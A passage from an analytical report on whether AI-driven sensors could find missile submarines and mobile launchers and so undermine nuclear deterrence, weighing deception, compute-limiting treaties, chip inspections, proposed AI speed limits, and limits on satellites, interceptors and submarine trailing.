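Pimpale claims that high costs, not physical limits, have prevented disarming strikes. That is mostly true of finding launchers with radar satellites, which Pimpale thinks a country could build today without any AI advantage. It is much less true of finding submarines, because a slow boat at patrol depth leaves almost no surface waves and returns almost no laser light. If satellites cost a tenth as much, a country could buy ten times as many for the same money, but the signal from the submarine would be no stronger.

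Clouds are another obstacle to lidar, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for good weather. If each of ten submarines were under a clear sky half the time, independently of the others, all ten would be under clear skies at the same time for only about nine hours a year, and the lidar would still miss any that were too deep.

AI research might instead lead to a better sensor. Pimpale's most ambitious example is a detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shield can stop. Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, so existing detectors can be enormous, and one in Japan holds about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale describes a possible way to make detectors much smaller but calls it speculative.

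In the longer version of the argument, no single method would find every submarine, so the attacker would combine several with interceptors and attacks on communications. This could work against noisy submarines in a small bastion, but the attacker would need either a new kind of sensor or a missile defence that could stop all of a submarine's missiles to succeed against quiet ones in the open ocean.

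### How fear of exposure could change behaviour

An attacker's system can affect what its rivals do even if it does not work. Geist and Lohn warn that a nearly effective system could be even more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that the target may feel it has to act before the attacker finishes the system. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes their warning that even a modest improvement in combining data about missiles might seriously weaken a state's sense of security.

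The most obvious response is to build more or different weapons. In 2015 Russia revealed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a response to America's missile defences and its ability to target Russian forces.

A state could also rely more on launch on warning. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason China moved towards it. But a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 10 minutes or less, and Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. A government could save time by letting officers or software make more of the decision.

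False alarms are more dangerous when leaders have less time to decide. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as a missile launch. Suppose one serious false alarm occurs every ten years and each has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear launch. The risk over 30 years is about 3%. If shorter decision times raise the chance to 5% per alarm, that risk rises to 14%.

Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes a related argument about automation. States that are confident in their second strike seem less likely than less confident states to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed, though Horowitz says it is too early to be certain.

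Dispersing missiles early is safer in one respect, because their crews do not have to fire within minutes. But it also looks like preparation to attack, and it puts more launchers on the road, where a rival has more chances to find them.

States could also fear AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. As a remedy, it proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* discusses this argument, which supports Pimpale's concern about a large AI lead but does not show that cheaper sensors could find submarines.

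### Geist's case that deception will preserve deterrence

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will not give commanders a complete view of the battlefield. Lin explains two reasons for this in a review of the book.

The first is that some of the data will be wrong, and an enemy will have planted some of the errors. A program needs a way to judge which reports to trust, and it cannot derive one from the reports alone. Adding sensors may not help, because their data may be unreliable too.

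The second is computational complexity. Suppose sensors report 80 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. That gives 2^80 possible combinations, or about 10^24. A computer that checked 400 trillion combinations per second would need about 96 years to check them all, and every extra vehicle would double the time, a problem that image searches avoid.

This second reason is weaker. A good program would not check every combination, and better algorithms can greatly reduce the work. Lin points out that the theory concerns the worst case, while commanders may usually face easier ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough, although a disarming strike allows little error, since even a small one could leave several launchers intact.

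Geist also expects the target to use countermeasures. A country knows its own forces better than its enemy does and can test decoys and other countermeasures against those forces in simulations, so Geist thinks AI would help the target more than the attacker. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. If an attacker could not tell how many of its tracks were real, it would have good reason not to strike.

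This argument has some historical support. When radar made bombers easier to detect, air forces flew them lower and used jamming and chaff, clouds of material that create false radar echoes. Countries responded to missile defences by adding decoys and extra warheads to their missiles.

But deception deters only attackers who know they might be fooled. An overconfident leader could still strike, and software that overstates its accuracy, like the US Air Force's missile detector, could encourage that mistake. The target country also cannot test its decoys against the attacker's secret sensors, so it might distrust even an excellent deception system enough to rely on launch on warning.

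## What a treaty limiting AI computing power could and could not constrain

Nuclear states could also respond by negotiating, and researchers have already drafted a treaty to limit AI computing power. Chips are convenient to limit because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and the largest training runs need thousands of them at once. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building dangerously capable AI, not to protect nuclear forces. It would protect missile submarines and mobile launchers only if hunting them also required computing on a scale that inspectors could detect.

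### How a compute treaty would work

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or number of chips above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't cap training compute. These rules don't cover a program that only recognises missile launchers, because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

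Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, and their draft treaty has four levels:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the treaty more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
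- For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must submit its code, data and planned computing in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing.
- Smaller runs need no report or approval.

The draft would also limit where chips can be. Any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. They would also monitor chip factories.

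Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had set out a technical basis for checking training through the chips themselves:

1. Software built into each chip saves part of the neural network's weights at random times, along with a hash, a short code that in practice only those weights would produce.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors check that training from this record would produce the saved weights.
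3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors can examine a random sample and nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspecting chips works best for catching very large training runs, because they leave traces on many chips. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. By the same formula, catching a 10²² FLOP run would take about 1,000 times as many inspections, or about 23 a year for every chip in the world.

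### The limits compared with a tracking model

The table compares these thresholds with two models described earlier, Meta's satellite model (about 2 × 10²² FLOP) and the standard image network (3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP).

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with Meta's satellite model | Compared with the standard image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | 10²⁵ | 500 times as much | 3 million times |
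| Draft treaty: ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 50 times | 300,000 times |
| Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 5 times | 30,000 times |
| Draft treaty: reporting and approval | 10²² | half as much | 3,000 times |

An attacker could train a specialised detector without breaking any of these rules. Sixteen H100s, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in 30 days. That is enough to train the standard image network about 6,000 times, on chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Developing a network of that size would take these chips less than two weeks, even if the whole programme used 2,600 times as much computing as the final training run, as in the image-model study described earlier.

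Of the specialised models discussed earlier, only Meta's satellite model would need approval. The same 16 chips could train it in 36 days, but the run would pass the reporting threshold after 18. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days to reach the threshold because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. A government that wanted to avoid reporting could train a model half the size.

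The limit on chips would do little to stop an attacker from running a detector, because the attacker would run short of satellites and sonar arrays long before running short of chips. Sixteen H100s running the standard network could search images of all of China at 1-metre resolution in about four minutes, or classify sound from about 24,000 sonar arrays at once.

These gaps are largely deliberate. Scher and colleagues worry that their definition of AI is too broad, and want it to exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems", which include launcher detectors. Shavit says that the inspection scheme does not cover small-scale training, even though small models can do serious harm, for example by providing computer vision for terrorist drones.

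A treaty could restrict an attacker more if it relied on large general models to combine intelligence. In the earlier example, a model that reassessed a million vehicles every minute needed about 83,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. But 90 H100s were enough if a small detector first narrowed the list to 1,100 vehicles. The draft treaty would require the owner to declare a group of that size, but Scher and colleagues think groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The owner could also divide the 90 chips into six unconnected groups, since each vehicle can be assessed separately. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid registration, but inspectors would have to discover the split.

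### Lower thresholds and the civilian computing they would catch

A threshold that covered the standard image network would have to be about 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting level. Covering the small sonar classifier described earlier would require a threshold ten times lower. One H100 can train the image network in two hours, and a gaming graphics card a tenth as fast could do it in less than a day.

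Chip inspections would almost never catch such a run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so the chance of a snapshot during a two-hour run is less than 1%. Saving snapshots every few minutes would record these runs but slow everyone's work, and the attacker could still use a gaming card.

The rule would also apply to a great deal of ordinary computing. Hospitals train networks of this size on medical scans, manufacturers train them to find faulty parts, and students train them for coursework. FLORO, the satellite model for ecology described earlier, used about 30 times as much computing as the standard network. Enforcing the rule on hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the chip limit from 16 H100s to eight, but eight could still train the standard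 network about 3,000 times a month.

A fixed threshold also weakens over time because developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as Meta's would fall below the reporting threshold in about eight months, and one that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the ban in just over two years. Satellite models may improve at a different rate. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

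*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately, but a change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. The treaty also bans research into more efficient ways of training general models. These measures could keep a limit on the largest models effective for longer. They would do little about launcher detectors, which already take far less computing power to train than the limit allows, and each reduction would bring the limit closer to the amount used in ordinary civilian work.

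### Rules on data, purpose and use

A treaty could instead prohibit training on particular data, such as images of missile launchers or recordings of missile submarines. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors could learn about the training data, the settings and the finished model's test scores, as well as the amount of computing. They could do some of this without seeing secret data directly, by running agreed checks jointly with the data's owner.

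The forbidden part of the training can be tiny. A government could train a satellite model on roads, crops and ordinary vehicles under full inspection, then secretly adapt it to recognize missile launchers. Ten passes over 1,000 launcher images would take Meta's satellite model less than 20 minutes on one H100. Adapting the standard network with 100 passes over the same images would take about six seconds.

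Inspectors could test a finished model on launcher images, but the images would have to be realistic. Russia and China would not want to supply good pictures of their launchers or recordings of their submarines, because a rival could use them to train a better detector. The United States would not want to supply its own images and recordings either, because they would reveal what its sensors can pick up.

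Limits on running models face a similar problem. Training a large model takes much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require slow cables in a data centre permitted only to run models, and check that nobody replaced them. They could also see how many chips were working and how much power the chips drew. But these checks would not show whether a model was counting lorries for a road planner or looking for missile launchers among the lorries.

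AI companies check some user requests, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons. But a military is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read its questions about an enemy's missiles, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard such monitoring would be. Their draft treaty also allows checks at sensitive sites to rely more on automated monitoring and less on physical access by foreign inspectors. That may be the only way to include military data centres, but it would mean less intrusive checks at the sites most likely to run tracking software.

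States could also ban the military use itself by prohibiting software designed to track second-strike forces. A precedent is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Other governments would have to rely on budgets, exercises, spies and whistleblowers to detect violations. Such evidence can be useful. Budget documents, for example, helped make the American programme to find mobile missiles public.

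But the same software has conventional uses. A navy needs to find attack submarines to protect its ships, and it often has to follow a submarine to learn its type. On land, China's DF-26 launchers are an especially difficult case because only some have a nuclear role. A program that finds the conventional ones for a war over Taiwan would find the nuclear ones too. A ban might still discourage officials from paying for systems with no conventional use, but it would give a worried government little assurance in a crisis.

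### Limits on frontier models and automated research

A compute treaty could have more effect on the indirect route, in which AI makes satellites, drones and interceptors cheaper to design. That route depends on general models that can do most engineering work, and inspectors can detect the largest training runs most easily. If every country stopped training stronger models before AI could do this work, sensors might never become cheap in the way Pimpale expects.

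The date of the agreement would therefore matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The researchers' draft agreement lets people keep using existing models and encourages research on specific applications, such as robotics and new materials, so it would allow an engineering company to design a radar satellite with models it already had.

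It could also adapt them. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 billion tokens of engineering documents would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s could do it in 11 days.

Running the model would not take many chips either. If each AI engineer processed 10 million tokens a day, sixteen H100s could in theory run about 280 of them with a model of that size, or 28 if the chips ran at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. Even 28 would amount to a small design office on unmonitored hardware, although a programme to build thousands of satellites would need many more.

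Pimpale suggests a treaty cap on the computing used for military research and development. Inspectors could measure how much computing a data centre does in total but would struggle to tell which part was military, because communications satellites and radar satellites require the same engineering. Pimpale also warns that a country falling behind must act early, because sufficiently capable models will already exist once its rival's lead is large enough.

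The main proposals of 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

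In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include testing, audits and a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The company is also delaying its next model and moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

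Ten successive waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 1.6 to 2.5 years. Ten waits of 14 days would add less than five months. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. A two-year delay could still help a country that needed time to build tunnels or quieter submarines. But the speed limit applies to AI that helps build AI, so the outline would not stop a company from using a new model to design satellites while it waited.

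The evaluators would not fill that gap. With access like that of employees, they could probably tell whether a company had respected the waiting period, but their job would be to check the safety of models and training, not to look for military projects. A defence contractor that trained a small sonar classifier would also not be a frontier AI company.

The speed limit could also change which country leads. If American companies waited 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies did not, three waits would use up the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates. Amodei wants to avoid this by keeping export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China, and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But a large American lead is the danger to nuclear stability that Pimpale describes. A slowdown that both countries observed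 would give them more time to adapt, but one combined with export controls could preserve or widen the gap between them.

### Limits on satellites, interceptors and seabed sensors

Since sensors limit an attacker more than computing does, a treaty might do better to limit the sensors. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, discusses how states could negotiate over the threat to second-strike forces. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, expects the nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide these forces at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. The evidence on quiet submarines makes that doubtful, but the options could be useful even if only launchers and noisy submarines become easier to find:

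- States could declare second-strike forces a sanctuary, meaning that they would not target them.
- They could make one another's behaviour more predictable by exchanging information, setting up secure links between leaders and discussing how to protect these forces.
- They could limit technologies and weapons, although Gottemoeller concedes that past attempts to control technology are not encouraging.

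Physical limits are usually easier to check than limits on software, but each has blind spots and would restrict other activities.

| Limit | What another country could observe | What could stay hidden | Other uses it would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits, antenna size and radar signals | How well software processes the echoes | Conventional war, flood and ice mapping, treaty verification |
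| Interceptors in orbit | Launches and numbers | Whether an ordinary-looking satellite can hit a missile | Defence against small attacks |
| Seabed arrays | Cable-laying ships and shore stations | Whether a cable is listening | Coastal defence, earthquake detection |
| Submarine sanctuaries | Intruders that the owner's sensors detect | Quiet intruders | Conventional anti-submarine warfare |
| Pledges not to trail | Collisions and trails that the target notices | Trails that it doesn't | Intelligence gathering, protection of ships |

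The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for limiting sensors. It restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, and limited the radars at those sites. It also capped certain other large radars at 3 million watt-square-metres (transmitting power multiplied by antenna area). In 1983 American satellites detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. It then dismantled the radar.

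A new treaty could use the same measure for satellites. The 21 large radars in the 2007 American study would have totalled 8.4 million watt-square-metres, about as much as 2,100 of ICEYE's small satellites. A limit on the total would stop a country from replacing a few large radars with many small ones. Other countries could estimate each satellite's antenna size and power from photographs taken by their own satellites. They could also record its signals with receivers on the ground, which would show how often each radar swept an area where launchers hide.

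But software could undermine such a limit. In the 2007 study, better processing made the same satellites far more likely to detect a slow launcher, and outside observers could not have seen the change. Gottemoeller argues more generally that limits on hardware will not be enough when software matters so much. A treaty would therefore need to set a low limit on satellites, but a low limit would be the hardest to agree on because governments want the satellites for conventional war. Companies sell radar images too, so their satellites would have to count toward the limit. Limits would be easier to agree on before the satellites exist, and Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

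Arms control depends on satellites. The ABM Treaty and several later agreements banned interference with the satellites that each side used to check compliance. Gottemoeller suggests extending this rule to newer sensor networks, which would make other limits easier to verify. The extended rule could also forbid the lasers and jamming used to hide mobile launchers. A state would then have to choose between a rule that helps it count its rival's missiles and countermeasures that protect its own. A compromise could protect occasional imaging for verification but not continuous tracking.

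Interceptors in orbit would be easier to count. The system Pimpale describes would have tens of thousands of them, and no country could launch that many in secret. The ABM Treaty banned missile defences in space, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002 and is now developing orbital interceptors for its Golden Dome programme. Pimpale estimates that stopping even one missile takes about 10,000 interceptors in orbit. A limit low enough to reassure Russia or China would therefore also prevent the United States from defending itself this way against North Korea. That makes agreement unlikely, even though the limit would be easy to verify and would remove the missile defences that much of Pimpale's argument depends on.

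Seabed sensors are much harder to limit. The 1971 Seabed Treaty prohibits nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond coastal waters but does not prohibit hydrophones. Other countries might see a ship laying a cable without knowing its purpose, and distributed acoustic sensing could turn an ordinary telecommunications cable into a sensor. A total ban would also remove the arrays that protect bastions. States could instead agree not to place arrays near one another's submarine bases, but the United States and Japan would then lose part of the network that watches for Chinese attack submarines.

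### Submarine sanctuaries and pledges not to trail

A submarine sanctuary would be an area where rival states agree not to send attack submarines or patrol aircraft. During the Cold War, Soviet officials proposed zones free of anti-submarine warfare, but the two sides never agreed on any. Gottemoeller's version is a promise not to target second-strike forces, with other measures to make it more believable.

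The size of the sanctuary matters because an attacker would know to look there. In Stefanick's campaign, searching 3 million square kilometres took about 187 days. If a treaty confined the five missile submarines to 600,000 square kilometres and the attacker broke the treaty, the search would take about 37 days. A sanctuary should therefore be at least as large as the area the submarines already use, and the treaty should let them leave it.

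The owner would also have to detect intruders, which is difficult if they are quiet. Publishing evidence of an intrusion could reveal how good the owner's sensors were, so it might prefer to say nothing. Attack submarines and warships could also shelter in the zone between missions in a conventional war. The United States would be especially reluctant to accept a Chinese sanctuary in the South China Sea, because other countries claim parts of that sea and American allies depend on routes through it.

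A pledge not to trail missile submarines would be simpler, and it could make a surprise attack much harder even if it were easy to break. Trailing submarines from port in peacetime is the most plausible way to avoid the long search that protects them. A navy that kept the pledge until a crisis began would have to start by searching. In Stefanick's model, it would then have almost no chance of finding all five boats within a week.

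The main weakness of a ban on trailing submarines is verification. The target of a good trail never notices it, so an absence of complaints would prove little. A navy could lead its submarines past friendly sensors to check for trailers, but the sensors would also miss some. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to prevent collisions and harassment between American and Soviet forces, mainly covered surface ships and aircraft. It did not ban underwater trailing, despite the submarine collisions of 1970.

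A more modest agreement could set minimum distances or keep attack submarines away from the entrances to missile submarine bases. These areas are small and close to shore, where the owner's sensors work best. This would protect missile submarines during the hours when they are easiest to detect and restrict other operations less than a sanctuary covering a whole sea.

### Whether a leading state would sign

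Pimpale objects that a state with a large lead has no reason to join a treaty that would benefit only its rival, and argues that traditional arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. This is a serious problem for limits on radar satellites. The United States has no mobile launchers to protect, so an equal limit would mainly help Russia and China. Neither could give up a comparable ability to find American missile submarines in return, because neither has one.

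Each country could accept a different limit. The United States might accept limits on satellites or interceptors if China limited its growing missile force, or if Russia gave up its nuclear-powered underwater drone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a country with an advantage can accept limits. The United States had the largest building programme and could probably have outbuilt its rivals, but it agreed to scrap ships along with Britain and Japan. In return, it got a cheaper navy and limits on theirs. However, a limit on tracking programs would be harder to verify than one on battleships, because nobody can measure a program's capabilities by counting.

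A leading state would also benefit if its rival felt safer, because a frightened rival could launch a missile at the leader's cities on a false alarm. A government that valued its lead mainly for bargaining might ignore this risk, since Pimpale expects the ability to disarm a rival to bring enormous leverage. But a government would have more reason to stop pursuing that ability if it doubted it could ever destroy the last few launchers.

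The length of the lead matters too. If Gottemoeller is right that the nuclear powers will become vulnerable at about the same time, the United States would be negotiating partly to protect its own submarines. But a state that expects to fall behind wants limits early, and the leader may wait until its advantage is almost gone. By then both sides would have built the sensors and would have to dismantle them or trust each other not to use them.

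By contrast, governments could join a compute treaty for reasons unrelated to nuclear forces. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their draft treaty, but argue that the risk of human extinction would justify joining for every country. If governments came to share that fear and signed, the treaty might slow the development of cheap sensors as a side effect, while leaving both sides free to train the small models that search for missiles.
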